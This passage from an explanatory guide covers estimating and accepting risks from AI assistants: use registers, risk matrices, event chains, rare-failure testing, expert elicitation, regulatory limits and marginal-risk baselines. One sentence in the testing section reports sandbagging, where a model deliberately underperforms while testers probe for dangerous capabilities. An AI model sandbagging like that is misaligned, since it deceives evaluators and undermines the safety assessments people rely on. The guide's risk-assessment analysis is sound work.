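| ChatGPT, anything for work | 51.6% | 32.2% (2026) |
| Claude, coursework | 19% (November 2025) | 12% (February 2026) |
| Claude, personal use | 35% (November 2025) | 42% (February 2026) |
| Claude, educational tasks | about 9% (start of 2025) | over 12% (August 2025) |

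The 10.2 per cent for tutoring is a share of ChatGPT messages and the 12 per cent for coursework is a share of Claude conversations, so the figures don't show that Claude's users study more. The ChatGPT data also leave out OpenAI's enterprise and education products, and OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) acknowledges that this understates educational use. Outsiders can do little to fill this gap. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) acknowledges that a handful of laboratories hold most of the data on real use and that the public datasets lean towards casual chat.

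Use also varies with the time of year and the day of the week, so an assessor who sampled a single ordinary weekday would miss these changes. The fall in coursework was partly due to students being on winter break. Anthropic (2026) found in its June edition that tax questions in the United States were eight times as common just before the filing deadline as on an average day in May. At weekends, personal use rose from about 35 per cent of conversations to just under half, with more medical questions and more requests for emotional support. Doctors' surgeries and school counsellors' offices tend to be closed then, so the people who might catch a bad answer are harder to reach.

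Some published categories of use are too broad to assess. *Americans use ChatGPT at work most to make decisions* (Rijo, 2026) reports that making decisions was the largest work use of ChatGPT in the United States, at 21.6 per cent of work requests. That category could include both choosing a printer and choosing whom to dismiss. The 165 work activities in OpenAI's *ChatGPT's expanding world of work* (2026), which covers nearly 100 countries, are a better first draft of a list. They range from programming to preparing teaching materials.

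Usage data cannot show what went wrong, so the assessor also needs incident records. Boine and Rolnick give the examples of lawyers who filed legal arguments citing court cases an AI system had invented, and of a man whose chatbot companion encouraged his plan to kill the Queen of England. Each incident is a reason to add a use to the list, but the assessor cannot work out from it how often such harm occurs, because nobody knows how many similar conversations ended harmlessly.

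The radio host's case also shows that a system can harm people who aren't using it. To find such people, the assessor has to talk to those the system may affect. Ziosi and colleagues cite a standard that, for self-driving cars, lists pedestrians, taxi unions, parking enforcers and disability advocates alongside drivers. They say there is evidence that involving such groups leads to fairer and more realistic descriptions of a problem, although methods for involving them systematically remain limited or little used. For a homework assistant, a teacher could explain what happens when half a class hands in the same wrong method, which chat logs would not show.

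### One row of a use register

The assessor can record the results in a use register, a table with one row for each class of use. Here is one row, set out vertically, for a hypothetical assistant that handles a million messages a day.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Use | Explaining school mathematics and checking a pupil's working, at home |
| Users | Secondary-school pupils with personal accounts |
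| People affected | The pupil; the teacher, who relies on homework to see what the class has understood |
| Frequency | About 20,000 messages a day |
| Worst credible harm | The pupil practises a wrong method for weeks and fails an exam that decides entry to a course |
| Party able to prevent it | The provider, by having a calculator program check the answers; a parent or teacher only if they see the chat |

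The assessor took the published tutoring share of 10.2 per cent, which gives 102,000 tutoring messages in a million, and guessed that a fifth of them are of this kind. The register should mark that fifth as a guess so that somebody replaces it when better data arrive.

The word "credible" excludes harms that depend on a chain of ten unlikely events from the harm column, but not harms that are merely rare. For example, a pupil working on an algebra problem might write that they want to hurt themselves. This is credible, and it needs its own row because the possible harm is death and different people could prevent it. The same pupil using the same assistant through a school account may need another row if a teacher can read the chats.

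The number of messages is therefore a poor guide to which uses need the most assessment. At this invented assistant's scale, the 1.9 per cent of messages about relationships and personal reflection would come to 19,000 a day, slightly fewer than those about mathematics homework. A small fraction of them could involve far worse harm than a failed exam.

The register will also go out of date. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that people use the product for a broader range of tasks over time. As a precaution, the assessor can keep a last row for uses that fit nowhere else and track its size. If reviewers read 1,000 random messages a month and the number in that row rises from 30 to 80, the assessor needs to read those 80 and add the missing uses.

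## Estimating the probability and severity of harm

Each row of a use register gives a number of uses and a worst credible harm. The assessor then has to estimate how often harm will occur and how bad it will be. Barrett and colleagues repeat the NIST framework's suggestions for evidence, which include past uses of AI in similar settings, public incident reports and feedback from people outside the development team. There may be little such evidence for a new use of a general-purpose system, so the assessor should choose a form of estimate that is no more precise than the evidence supports.

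For the most advanced models, companies that sign the EU's voluntary Code of Practice must estimate both the probability and severity of harm. Measure 3.4 of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the Code on systemic risks, lets them do so qualitatively, semi-quantitatively or quantitatively. One of the Code's examples is the single word "moderate", and another pairs a range of percentages with a range of damage in euros. The estimation methods must be at least state of the art, even when the estimate is a single word.

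Suppose parents ask an assistant how much medicine to give a sick child, and it occasionally recommends far too much. Here is one hypothetical estimate of that risk, stated in four forms from least to most precise.

| Form | The estimate | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinal score | 3 out of 5 | How much worse a 3 is than a 2 |
| Risk matrix | Probability "yearly", severity "serious" | Where in each band the risk lies |
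| Scenario chain | One child a year in hospital, as the product of four figures | How far off each figure could be |
| Probability distribution | Probably between 0.2 and 5 children a year, with 1 in the middle | Causes of harm that nobody has thought of |

### Scores and expected harm

An ordinal score ranks risks without measuring the distance between them. That is enough for rough sorting, but people tend to multiply probability scores by severity scores, which can rank risks wrongly. Suppose each step up a five-point scale represents a tenfold increase in probability or severity. A risk that scores 1 for probability and 5 for severity gets 1 × 5 = 5, and one that scores 2 for probability and 3 for severity gets 2 × 3 = 6. But the first risk is ten times as large, because it is a tenth as likely and a hundred times as severe.

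Adding the scores gives 6 and 5, which is the right order. The shipping index reproduced in the UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices*, a guidance page for military projects, adds its scores for this reason. Addition works only if each step on both scales multiplies the value by the same factor, which is rarely true of scales made of words such as "minor" and "significant".

With real quantities, multiplication is correct:

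expected harm = number of uses × probability of harm per use × severity of harm.

Multiplying probability by severity is useful for comparing everyday harms, but it can make very different risks look the same. For example, suppose an assistant is used ten million times a year, and one use in 1,000 produces a wrong answer that costs somebody €10. Those errors cost €100,000 a year. If one use in ten billion also contributes to an accident that costs €100 million, the chance of that accident is one in 1,000 each year, so its expected cost is also €100,000 a year.

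The €10 mistake happens about 27 times a day, and the provider can notice it, refund it and fix it. The accident has a 1 per cent chance of happening in the next ten years, and refunds would not undo it. Its expected cost also depends almost entirely on an accident rate that nobody can check. If the true rate is one in a billion, the expected cost is €1 million a year, and the provider would most likely still have seen no accidents. The assessor should therefore report rare, very large harms separately instead of averaging them with other harms.

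Severity is hard to express in euros because somebody has to price an injury, and violations of rights are even harder to price. The total also doesn't show how much of the harm falls on any one person, which matters when the provider sets a limit.

### How a risk matrix can reverse the order

A risk matrix is a grid with bands of probability along one side and bands of severity along the other. The assessor finds the cell where a risk belongs and reads off its colour, usually green, yellow or red. Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, showed that a matrix can rate the smaller of two risks higher.

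Suppose a risk matrix divides probability at 1 per cent and severity at €100 and €1,000, and an assistant that helps people claim benefits has two faults.

| Fault | Chance per household per year | Loss | Probability band | Severity band | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misses a small supplement | 1.1% | €110 | Upper | Middle | €1.2 |
| Enters the wrong start date | 0.9% | €990 | Lower | Middle | €8.9 |

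The matrix ranks the missed supplement higher because both losses fall in the same severity band and its probability is just high enough to reach the next probability band. But the wrong start date costs households more than seven times as much on average, so a provider that follows the matrix's ranking will fix the less costly fault first.

Moving the lines between cells only shifts the problem to another pair of risks, because combinations of probability and severity with the same expected loss form a sloping curve on the grid, while the cell edges are vertical and horizontal. Narrower bands reduce the error but do not remove it. The Ministry of Defence gives the example of bands that each cover a factor of ten, where the expected losses of two risks in the same cell can still differ by a factor of 100. Cox found that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small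 fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, for example less than 10 per cent.

A risk matrix ranks risks least reliably when frequent harms are mild and severe harms are rare. Cox showed that it can then lead to worse decisions than ranking the risks at random. General-purpose assistants fit this pattern well, because they make small mistakes often and contribute to disasters very rarely, if ever.

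Eight to Late's blog post *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) explains Cox's conditions for a logically sound risk matrix. Every red risk must be larger than every green one, and a steadily growing risk must pass through yellow between green and red. Equal risks should get the same colour, at least at the extremes. Only one colouring of a three-by-three matrix meets all these conditions. The entire lowest-probability row and lowest-severity column are green, the cell where probability and severity are both highest is red, and the other three cells are yellow.

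Under Cox's rules, a catastrophe in the lowest probability band is always green, however many people it would kill, because the band extends down to zero and a harm with no chance of happening poses no risk. This is awkward for AI, because an assessor who follows the rules may stop looking at the catastrophe. Colouring the cell red to be safe would break the rules. In practice few people follow them. A review of oil-industry papers in JPT, a petroleum engineering magazine, found that most had coloured their cells inconsistently.

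Assessors can also lower a rating without making anything safer by splitting one risk into several, which the Ministry of Defence calls "accident splitting". If an assistant's wrong doses put one child a year in hospital, an assessor could record a separate risk for each of ten medicines, each at one child every ten years. If the frequency bands are tenfold, each of these risks falls one band lower than the single risk would. A use register makes this easy because its author decides how finely to divide the uses, so the provider should fix the classes of use before anyone starts rating them.

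### When a matrix is good enough

*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) argues for replacing matrices with fully quantitative assessment. Cox concluded, more mildly, that people should use matrices with caution and explain the judgements behind them. If a provider has good data for only 20 of the 300 risks in its register, a matrix gives it a starting point, and inventing precise figures for the other 280 would not improve the assessment.

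The Ministry of Defence recommends the matrix for an initial screening of safety issues and for deciding how senior a manager must approve each one. It also values the matrix as a picture that non-specialists can understand, but this advantage is smaller than it seems. *How People Understand Risk Matrices* (Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues, 2021) reports two online experiments with 2,699 people in total. In one, people who saw a standard matrix scored 7.6 out of 18 on questions that compared risks, and people who read a short text scored 7.2, a difference that could be due to chance.

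Changing the labels, which a provider can do in an afternoon, helped far more. Each band in the experiments was five times the previous one, but the usual labels of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 don't show this. When Sutherland and colleagues labelled the bands 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625 instead, the average score rose from 7.6 to 10.4.

A matrix is therefore good enough for sorting risks if numbers define its bands, its labels show the true steps between them, and the assessor adds error bars to uncertain estimates. Anything potentially catastrophic should go straight to closer analysis, whatever its colour. Experts should also make their estimates before they see the coloured grid. The Ministry of Defence warns that they may otherwise choose values that attract less attention from management. Another weakness is the lack of any objective way to check a matrix against events. *Warnings based on risk matrices*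 (Taggart and Wilke, 2025), from Australia's Bureau of Meteorology, addresses this by proposing a framework for issuing graded warnings and evaluating them consistently. However, AI providers, unlike weather forecasters, often don't find out within days whether they were right.

Even a well-made risk matrix cannot show whether a risk meets a numerical limit or how large the total risk is, and the Ministry of Defence advises against using one for either purpose. A provider can use a matrix to choose which entries in the risk register to examine first, but needs a more precise method to decide whether to accept a serious risk.

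### Following a scenario link by link

An estimate is easier to check when the assessor breaks it into steps. Engineers do this with an event tree, a diagram that starts with one event and branches wherever things can go well or badly. A fault tree starts from the accident and works back to its causes. Ziosi and colleagues note that nuclear engineers combine the two. The assessor estimates the probability of one path through an event tree by multiplying the probabilities along it. The path below ends with a child in hospital.

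| Link | Invented estimate | What is left each year |
|---|---|---|
| A parent asks for a dose | 200,000 a year | 200,000 requests |
| The safeguards fail and the answer is far too high | 1 in 1,000 | 200 wrong answers |
| The parent gives that dose without checking the packet | 1 in 10 | 20 overdoses |
| The child needs hospital treatment | 1 in 20 | 1 child |

Assessors can use the chain to compare remedies. Halving the assistant's error rate would halve the harm, and so would halving the share of parents who don't check, perhaps with a reminder beside every dose. Wolters Kluwer, a software vendor, makes a similar point about matrices, arguing that assessors would do better to map out accident scenarios and check that the critical controls work than to debate whether a probability is a 3 or a 4.

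Each probability must apply to the cases that got through the previous link. Suppose half the requests come at night, when tired parents type hurried questions. At night the safeguards fail 1.5 times in 1,000 and 15 per cent of parents don't check, while by day the figures are 0.5 in 1,000 and 5 per cent. The averages are still 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10, and multiplying them gives 20 overdoses a year. But night requests lead to 22.5 and day requests to 2.5, for a total of 25. Multiplying the averages misses a fifth of the harm because the safeguards fail more often when parents are less likely to check.

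An estimate calculated from several figures is limited by the least certain one. For example, nobody may have measured how many parents check the packet, and the share who don't could be anywhere from 1 in 30 to 1 in 3. The estimate would then range from one to ten children in hospital every three years. Measuring the assistant's error rate more precisely would not narrow that range, so the provider should fund a survey of parents first.

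### Giving a range instead of a figure

If two links are each uncertain by a factor of ten, the extremes are a hundredfold apart, from 0.1 to 10 children a year, but both guesses are unlikely to be that far off in the same direction. To allow for this, the assessor gives each uncertain link a probability distribution, which shows how likely each value is. A computer then draws a value for every link, multiplies the values together, and repeats this thousands of times.

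Suppose that each of the two links has a 90 per cent chance of lying within its tenfold range, that the errors are unrelated, and that a guess is as likely to be three times too high as three times too low. The result is then 90 per cent likely to lie between about 0.2 and 5 children a year. Half the simulated results are below 1, but the average is about 1.6, because the high results are much further from the middle than the low ones. An assessor who reports only the middle figure of one child a year therefore understates the expected harm by more than a third.

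Severity should also be estimated as a distribution, so that the estimate includes every possible outcome. Suppose one child a year goes to hospital and one in 50 of those children dies, which means an average of one death every 50 years. Someone filling in a matrix has to choose between "hospital treatment, yearly" and "death, every 50 years", and the Ministry of Defence acknowledges that this choice can be difficult.

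Finer methods can make an estimate look more certain than it is. Ziosi and colleagues warn that numerical scores can compress uncertainty and create a false sense of precision. They also found that work on advanced AI often mentions risk measures with little or no explanation of how they were derived. A range with reasons is more useful than a figure with two decimal places. If an assessor cannot defend even a range, an estimate of "unknown" is more useful to the decision-maker than either.

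### What testing can show

Before release, the provider can measure how often the safeguards fail, which is one step in the chain of events leading to harm. It asks the assistant questions about doses and counts the dangerous answers. Often it will find none, but the true rate may still be above zero.

If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that leaves at least a 5 per cent chance of this result is about 3/*n*. Medical researchers call this the rule of three, and according to *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, it works for samples of more than 30. After 3,000 trials without a failure, the assessor can say with 95 per cent confidence that the assistant fails less than once in 1,000 times. In the example above, a failure rate of one in 1,000 was enough to put a child in hospital every year.

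Rare, grave failures need far more trials:

3 ÷ 30,000,000 = 1/10,000,000.

A provider needs about 30 million trials without a failure to show that a failure happens less than once in ten million uses. At one trial a second, that takes almost a year. Running many copies of the system at once shortens the wait, but a person or an automated grader still has to judge 30 million answers. If one trial fails, the provider needs about 47 million trials in total.

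The 3/*n* figure is an upper limit, and an assessor who treats it as the best estimate can badly overestimate the probability of harm. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a paper on drug safety, notes that the rule can make a side effect that nobody saw in clinical trials look more common than it is. If no harm occurs in 300 trials, the limit is 1 per cent, whether the true rate is 0.9 per cent or one in a billion.

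A newer method gets more information from each trial. Because the same prompt can produce a safe answer many times and then a harmful one, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimated the probability of a harmful answer for each test prompt. The highest probabilities rose predictably as the number of prompts grew, so they fitted a line to the ten worst prompts and extended it. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86 per cent of the forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the actual value. That is accurate enough for a tenfold band, but relying on ten prompts makes a forecast sensitive to which ones happened to be in the test.

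In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) asked five small open models 313 harmful questions. When Llama-3.1-8B gave only its most likely answer to each question, 1.6 per cent of the answers were harmful. When it answered each question 10,000 times, 74 per cent of the questions produced at least one harmful answer. To avoid needing so many attempts, they altered the model so that it gave harmful answers more often, then corrected for the alteration. If the altered model is 1,000 times as likely as the original to give a certain harmful answer, that answer counts as a thousandth of a failure. This let them estimate a probability of about one in 10,000 from 500 samples.

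This saves a lot of computing, but it requires access to the model's internal workings, which a school or hospital renting a commercial assistant won't have. The method also measures only harmful answers, so the assessor still needs to estimate the other steps that lead to harm.

### Why test prompts may not resemble real use

The rule of three assumes that the trials are a random sample of what people will ask, but test prompts seldom are. A tester may write "What is the correct dose for a child weighing 14 kilograms?", while a tired parent may leave out the weight, misspell the medicine and not mention that the child has already had some.

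Suppose messages of a certain kind make up 2 per cent of real requests and the assistant gets 5 per cent of them dangerously wrong. These messages alone would cause one failure in every 1,000 requests, on average. If the test contains no messages of this kind, the provider could run 30 million trials without a failure and still not detect the problem.

Angell and colleagues found that harmless-looking rewrites of a question could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. Running the same 300 prompts 100,000 times each would therefore produce 30 million answers but test only 300 situations. If none of the answers were harmful, the assessor would learn a lot about those 300 prompts but could still rule out only that more than about 1 per cent of real requests are of a dangerous kind.

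Jones and colleagues assume in their forecasts that test prompts and real prompts come from the same source. They suggest that data from a trial release can partly correct a mismatch, but can't account for later changes in use. Barrett and colleagues add the problem of sandbagging, in which a model performs below its ability while testers are looking for dangerous capabilities, so a low score may understate what the model can do. The assessor should therefore treat a test that finds no harm as evidence about the tested prompts only, and widen the range of the risk estimate for everything else until monitoring data arrive.

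### Probabilistic risk assessment

Engineers in the nuclear and space industries have long used probabilistic risk assessment, which combines analysis of chains of events with test results and judgement. For a nuclear plant, they identify the chains that could damage the reactor core, estimate the probability of each, and look for where a safeguard would help most. They can use records of how often individual parts fail.

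*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero et al., 2025) explains why probabilistic risk assessment does not carry over directly to AI. Engineers can't divide a neural network into components with known failure rates, as they can with a power grid. Further training or a new release can change the network's behaviour, and an advanced system might fail in a way that isn't on the engineers' diagram.

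Their version keeps the chains but changes how the assessor builds them and fills them in. The assessor goes through the system's capabilities, knowledge and access, asks what harm each could lead to, and traces the path from the system to the people affected. Ziosi and colleagues note that the method also works backwards from harms, which should catch some paths that a search from one end would miss. For each path, the assessor places probability and severity in broad bands, such as factors of ten, and records the evidence and assumptions. A workbook then combines the results into a report card.

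The recorded assumptions may be more useful than the report card. In the medicine example, the assessor would record that the failure rate of 1 in 1,000 applies to one version of the assistant and to questions in English. When the provider releases a new version or opens the service in Poland, anyone can see which figure needs replacing. The broad bands suit the limited evidence, but if a band stretches from well below the provider's limit to well above it, the provider needs more evidence before it can call the risk acceptable.

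### Asking experts

Where there are no records or useful tests, someone has to make an informed guess. Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, tried to turn test scores into probabilities this way. They divided a criminal attack on a large company into six parts: the number of attackers, the number of attempts, three stages that must succeed, and the damage. They asked experts about only one of the stages, creating working malicious software.

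The experts saw five computer security puzzles from a set called Cybench. The fastest human teams had taken between seven minutes and five and a half hours to solve them. For each puzzle, the experts estimated the attackers' chance of success with an AI model that could solve that puzzle but none harder. Professional forecasters had put the chance without AI at 25 per cent. The experts made private estimates, discussed them in two separate groups and then revised them, with 15 minutes for each puzzle.

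The experts put the chance at 30 to 35 per cent with the models of late 2024, and at 40 to 65 per cent with a model that could solve the hardest puzzles. If nothing else in the chain changed, the higher range would mean 1.6 to 2.6 times as many successful attacks as without AI. But AI could also attract more attackers or help with the other stages, and the experts did not estimate these effects.

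The disagreement between the groups is at least as informative as the averages. For the second-hardest puzzle, the remaining experts in one group settled on 55 to 60 per cent, while the two remaining experts in the other settled on 33 per cent. The first group thought that many criminals lack technical skill and would gain a lot from such a model. The second thought that puzzles reveal little about the messier work of a real attack. Murray and colleagues recognise that more puzzles would not settle this, and they recommend studies that directly measure how much AI helps people with the real task.

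The discussion also seems to have brought estimates closer together within each group. One expert in the higher group had privately said 40 per cent for that puzzle, then moved to 55 after hearing two colleagues who had said 55 and 60. The colleagues may have had better arguments, but the same expert might well have given a lower final figure in the other group. Only seven experts answered all the questions, and Murray and colleagues excluded two of them for misunderstanding what they had to estimate. The study is good evidence that the method can expose a disagreement, but it only weakly supports any particular percentage.

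Experience in a field does not guarantee good estimates either. *Do experts agree when assessing risks?* describes two studies at a large European airline. Only four of 14 experienced pilots proved reliable enough to use as experts, and ten accident investigators showed low to moderate agreement when they rated the same 12 real events. A provider should therefore test its experts on questions with known answers before relying on them for questions whose answers are unknown.

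Later projects have widened the approach. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) links every figure in a scenario to a measurable indicator, and each expert gives a confidence interval as well as a best guess. The intervals can go straight into a simulation like the one for the medicine doses, whereas a best guess alone would hide the expert's doubt. Ziosi and colleagues report that researchers have applied this kind of modelling to nine cybersecurity scenarios.

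*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence (2026)* surveyed 272 experts from research, government, industry and civil society. For each type of risk, the experts divided their probabilities among levels of severity, from negligible to catastrophic, over the next five years. The estimates covered ten kinds of harm, including physical injury, financial loss and unequal treatment. The experts did this for two scenarios, one of which assumes that governments and organisations make practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks.

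Asking for a whole distribution avoids having to choose between the most likely outcome and the worst one, and comparing the two scenarios can indicate how much the experts expect those efforts to achieve. A provider can use such a survey to check that it has not overlooked a type of harm, but it cannot copy the probabilities into its risk register, because they describe AI in general over five years, not how often a particular assistant tells a parent the wrong dose.

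## Choosing how much risk to accept

Once an assessor has estimated a risk, somebody has to decide whether it is low enough. Regulators in older industries have long written acceptance criteria for this decision. The criteria rest on different ideas of what makes a risk acceptable, so a system can pass one and fail another.

In *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), sorts rules for deciding how much risk to accept by three basic ideas. A regulator can guarantee everyone a minimum level of protection, weigh the cost of each safeguard against the harm it prevents, or insist on the best safeguards available. Other rules compare a new system with an old one, or rely on the consent of the people exposed to the risk.

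### Fixed limits

A fixed limit caps the risk to any one person, on the principle that everyone has a right to some protection however much others benefit. For the risk of death, the UK's Health and Safety Executive sets the limit at 1 in 1,000 a year for workers and 1 in 10,000 a year for members of the public who have the risk imposed on them. It considers a risk below 1 in a million a year "broadly acceptable" and usually asks for more safeguards only if they are reasonably practicable.

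*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) reports the same two figures for the public, per plant per year, from Britain's nuclear regulator. It also reports a limit from 1988 American aviation guidance, under which failures that would prevent an aircraft from flying on and landing safely should happen no more than once in a billion flight-hours.

These numbers are hard to apply to general-purpose AI. HSE describes its figures as guidelines and says that "these limits rarely bite", because they are based on the activities that are hardest to control. In 1999/2000 the death rate among British construction workers was 1 in 21,438, about a twentieth of the limit for workers. A provider that adopted 1 in 10,000 for a chat assistant would be using a maximum meant for the most difficult industries as its target.

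The unit of a failure rate matters as much as the number. If a country's airlines fly 50 million hours a year, one failure in a billion flight-hours means one every 20 years. If an assistant handles ten billion conversations a week, one failure in a billion conversations means ten every week.

A limit also has to specify which risks it covers. Koessler and colleagues describe how American rocket launches once had separate limits of 30 in a million for debris, toxic gas and blast. Regulators replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three together, which is close to the sum of the old limits. If a provider applies a limit separately to each hazard in its register, it can get round the limit by splitting one accident into several entries, just as it can with a risk matrix.

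Regulators also disagree on the level of acceptable risk. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the British limit for transporting dangerous substances was 1 in 10,000 a year and the Swiss limit for fixed installations and tunnels was 1 in a billion. The Swiss limit is 100,000 times stricter, and differences between the activities can hardly explain a gap that large. Most regulators seem to have copied their limits from other industries or countries, and few have worked them out from costs and benefits.

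Setting a risk limit in advance stops a company from adjusting the limit to fit its risk estimate, but the company can still bias the estimate. Koessler and colleagues suggest assigning different steps in the chain that leads to harm to different assessors, which makes it harder for anyone to skew the result.

### As low as reasonably practicable

HSE applies ALARP to risks between its two limits, and this requires a safety measure unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to its benefit. Suppose a provider can add a dose checker that costs €300,000 a year and prevents ten children's hospital stays a year, and it values preventing each stay at €20,000. The checker costs one and a half times its €200,000 benefit, which is not grossly disproportionate, so the provider has to add it. If a further measure would cost €20 million to prevent one more stay, a thousand times its benefit, the provider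 may leave it out.

The rule is less helpful between those two cases, where people can disagree about whether a factor of five counts as gross disproportion. Koessler and colleagues note that critics have called ALARP vague and blamed it for excessive caution and for stifling innovation.

HSE avoids many of these arguments by starting with established good practice, which it expects companies to follow whatever their risk estimates are. If good practice requires a guard on a machine, the guard must stay on even when somebody uses the machine for only a minute. This approach would suit AI, where risk estimates are poor, but new hazards often have no established good practice. Requiring the most advanced safeguards everywhere would be excessive. HSE gives the example of requiring a furniture factory to be as clean as a factory making medicines. Requiring a quiz app to have the checks needed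 in a hospital would be similar.

### A small risk to each of a billion people

A limit on individual risk can hide an enormous total. Suppose a billion people use an assistant, each has ten conversations a week, and one conversation in ten million leads to grave harm. HSE's limits concern deaths, so let the harm be a death. Then

1,000,000,000 × 10 × 1/10,000,000 = 1,000 deaths a week,

or 52,000 a year. Each user has 520 conversations a year, so the risk to each user is

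520 × 1/10,000,000 = 0.000052 a year, or about 1 in 19,000.

That is roughly half of HSE's limit of 1 in 10,000 for the public, so the assistant meets it. The risk is still far above one in a million, so the provider must make it as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). With a billion users, a safeguard that cost €50 million a year and halved the deaths would cost about €1,900 for each death prevented. That is not grossly disproportionate, so the provider would have to adopt it. But if the provider had already taken every practicable measure and 52,000 people still died each year, neither the individual limit nor ALARP would rule out the assistant.

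People might not notice the deaths caused by the assistant, because they would add about half of one per cent to the deaths that happen anyway. HSE puts the ordinary risk of death at about 1 in 100 a year, averaged over a lifetime, which comes to ten million deaths a year among a billion people.

Some users also face much more risk than the average. Somebody who has 100 conversations a week runs a risk of about 1 in 1,900, well over the limit. If all the deaths occur among the most vulnerable 5 per cent of users, each of those 50 million people runs a risk of about 1 in 960. HSE therefore assesses the risk to hypothetical people, such as the person most exposed, and the provider of an assistant should do the same before it says that anybody is within the limit.

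Regulators have separate criteria for total harm because, as HSE acknowledges, a low average risk to each person can add up to a total that society will not accept. HSE considers an industrial site's risk intolerable if the chance of an accident killing 50 or more people is greater than 1 in 5,000 a year. The figure comes from the industrial installations at Canvey Island on the Thames. Parliament discussed the risk there, and ministers judged it just tolerable after improvements.

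Some regulators are stricter about larger accidents. Under the Dutch nuclear rule that Koessler and colleagues describe, an accident that kills ten people may have a probability of at most 1 in 100,000 a year. The limit is 1 in 10 million for 100 deaths and 1 in 1 billion for 1,000 deaths, so an accident that kills ten times as many people must be a hundred times less likely.

Under a literal reading, neither criterion would rule out the assistant, because both apply to single events and the assistant's victims die one at a time in different places. HSE also warns that its criterion is directly applicable only to major industrial installations, but the reason behind it still applies to the assistant. If one faulty update caused all of a week's deaths, it would be fair to treat them as one accident with 1,000 victims, which the Dutch rule would allow only once in a billion years.

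A cap on the number of grave harms per year, however they are spread, would fit a chat assistant better. If the cap is 100 deaths a year and the assistant has 520 billion conversations a year, it may cause a death in at most one conversation in 5.2 billion. By the rule of three, a provider would need almost 16 billion tests without a failure to show this before release. In practice, the provider would have to release the assistant gradually and watch what happens.

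A cap on total deaths needs to be paired with a limit on the risk to each person. Otherwise a service with a thousandth as many users as another could be a thousand times as dangerous to each of them and still meet the cap. The cap also needs to cover the whole market, because ten companies with 100 million users each could all meet a cap of 100 deaths and together cause 1,000.

Whichever limit applies, an uncertain estimate needs a safety margin. If the estimate of 1 in 19,000 could be wrong by a factor of three, the true risk could be as high as 1 in 6,400, which is over the limit. Koessler and colleagues recommend a larger margin for more serious and irreversible harms.

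### No worse than the existing system

People who cannot agree on a numerical limit for risk may still agree that a new system should not be worse than the old one. European transport regulation calls this rule *globalement au moins aussi bon* (GAMAB), or "globally at least as good", meaning that a new system must not be more dangerous than the existing state of the art (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, 2025).

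Suppose a health service's telephone line tells parents the wrong dose of a medicine once in 500 calls, and an AI assistant does so once in 1,000 questions. The assistant passes if the standard is the line's error rate. But if the line took 10,000 calls a year and the assistant gets a million questions, wrong doses rise from 20 a year to 1,000. Whether that is worse depends on what the parents asking the other 990,000 questions would have done without the assistant, since some would have read the packet and others would have guessed.

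The word "globally" also allows gains for one group to offset losses for another, so a fair comparison has to hold for each group. Suppose 90% of the questions are in English, and the assistant answers one in 2,000 of them wrongly, while the rest are in Polish, and it answers one in 200 of those wrongly. Overall, the assistant still gives about half as many wrong answers as the telephone line, but parents who write in Polish are two and a half times as likely to get a wrong dose as they were by telephone, assuming the line served both groups equally well.

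Requiring a new system to be "no worse" than the old one also takes a reliable figure for the old system, which is often missing. *MARIA* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) observes that the correct answers needed to score either system may be expensive, delayed or unknowable, especially for long-standing processes that people deem safe by convention. It proposes a way to compare the two systems without those answers. This helps a buyer choose between them, but if nobody knows how dangerous the old system was, "no worse" could still mean very dangerous. Where people are the baseline, *Position* (Wei, Paskov and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI researchers need to measure human performance more rigorously and report it more openly.

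### The dispute over marginal risk

AI developers use a similar rule when they assess marginal risk, the risk that a system adds to a chosen baseline. Williams and colleagues consider this sensible in general. Catastrophes are rare and depend on circumstances, so their absolute probability is hard to estimate, but a comparison can still be informative. The comparison also separates the effect of a release from the risk that already existed. For example, if a burglar can find instructions for opening a lock in any library, an assistant that repeats them adds little risk.

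The size of the increase should be expressed as an absolute number rather than a percentage. Koessler and colleagues point out that a 5 per cent rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5 per cent rise in deaths from shark attacks. Some risks have no baseline to compare against, and *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* makes an exception for scenarios in which people lose control of an AI system for this reason.

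When risk is measured against a baseline, the choice of baseline largely determines the result. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) uses a world in which attackers make no significant use of AI. Alaga and Chen (2025), in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, call this a pre-AI baseline. A post-AI baseline includes the most dangerous models already available, so it rises whenever someone releases a more dangerous one. Alaga and Chen reviewed developers' safety policies and found them inconsistent about which baseline applied. They warn that with a rising baseline, each model can look safe while the combined risk of all models becomes unacceptable.

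Suppose a company accepts any release that raises the yearly risk of some disaster by no more than 10% over the previous model. If each release raises the risk by the full 10%, 24 releases in a row will pass while the risk grows almost tenfold (1.1²⁴). If the company had kept the first model as its baseline and allowed a total increase of 50%, the fifth release would have failed. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) makes the same objection to using existing models as the baseline, and calls it bad policy for open-weight models in particular, whose trained parameters anyone can download.

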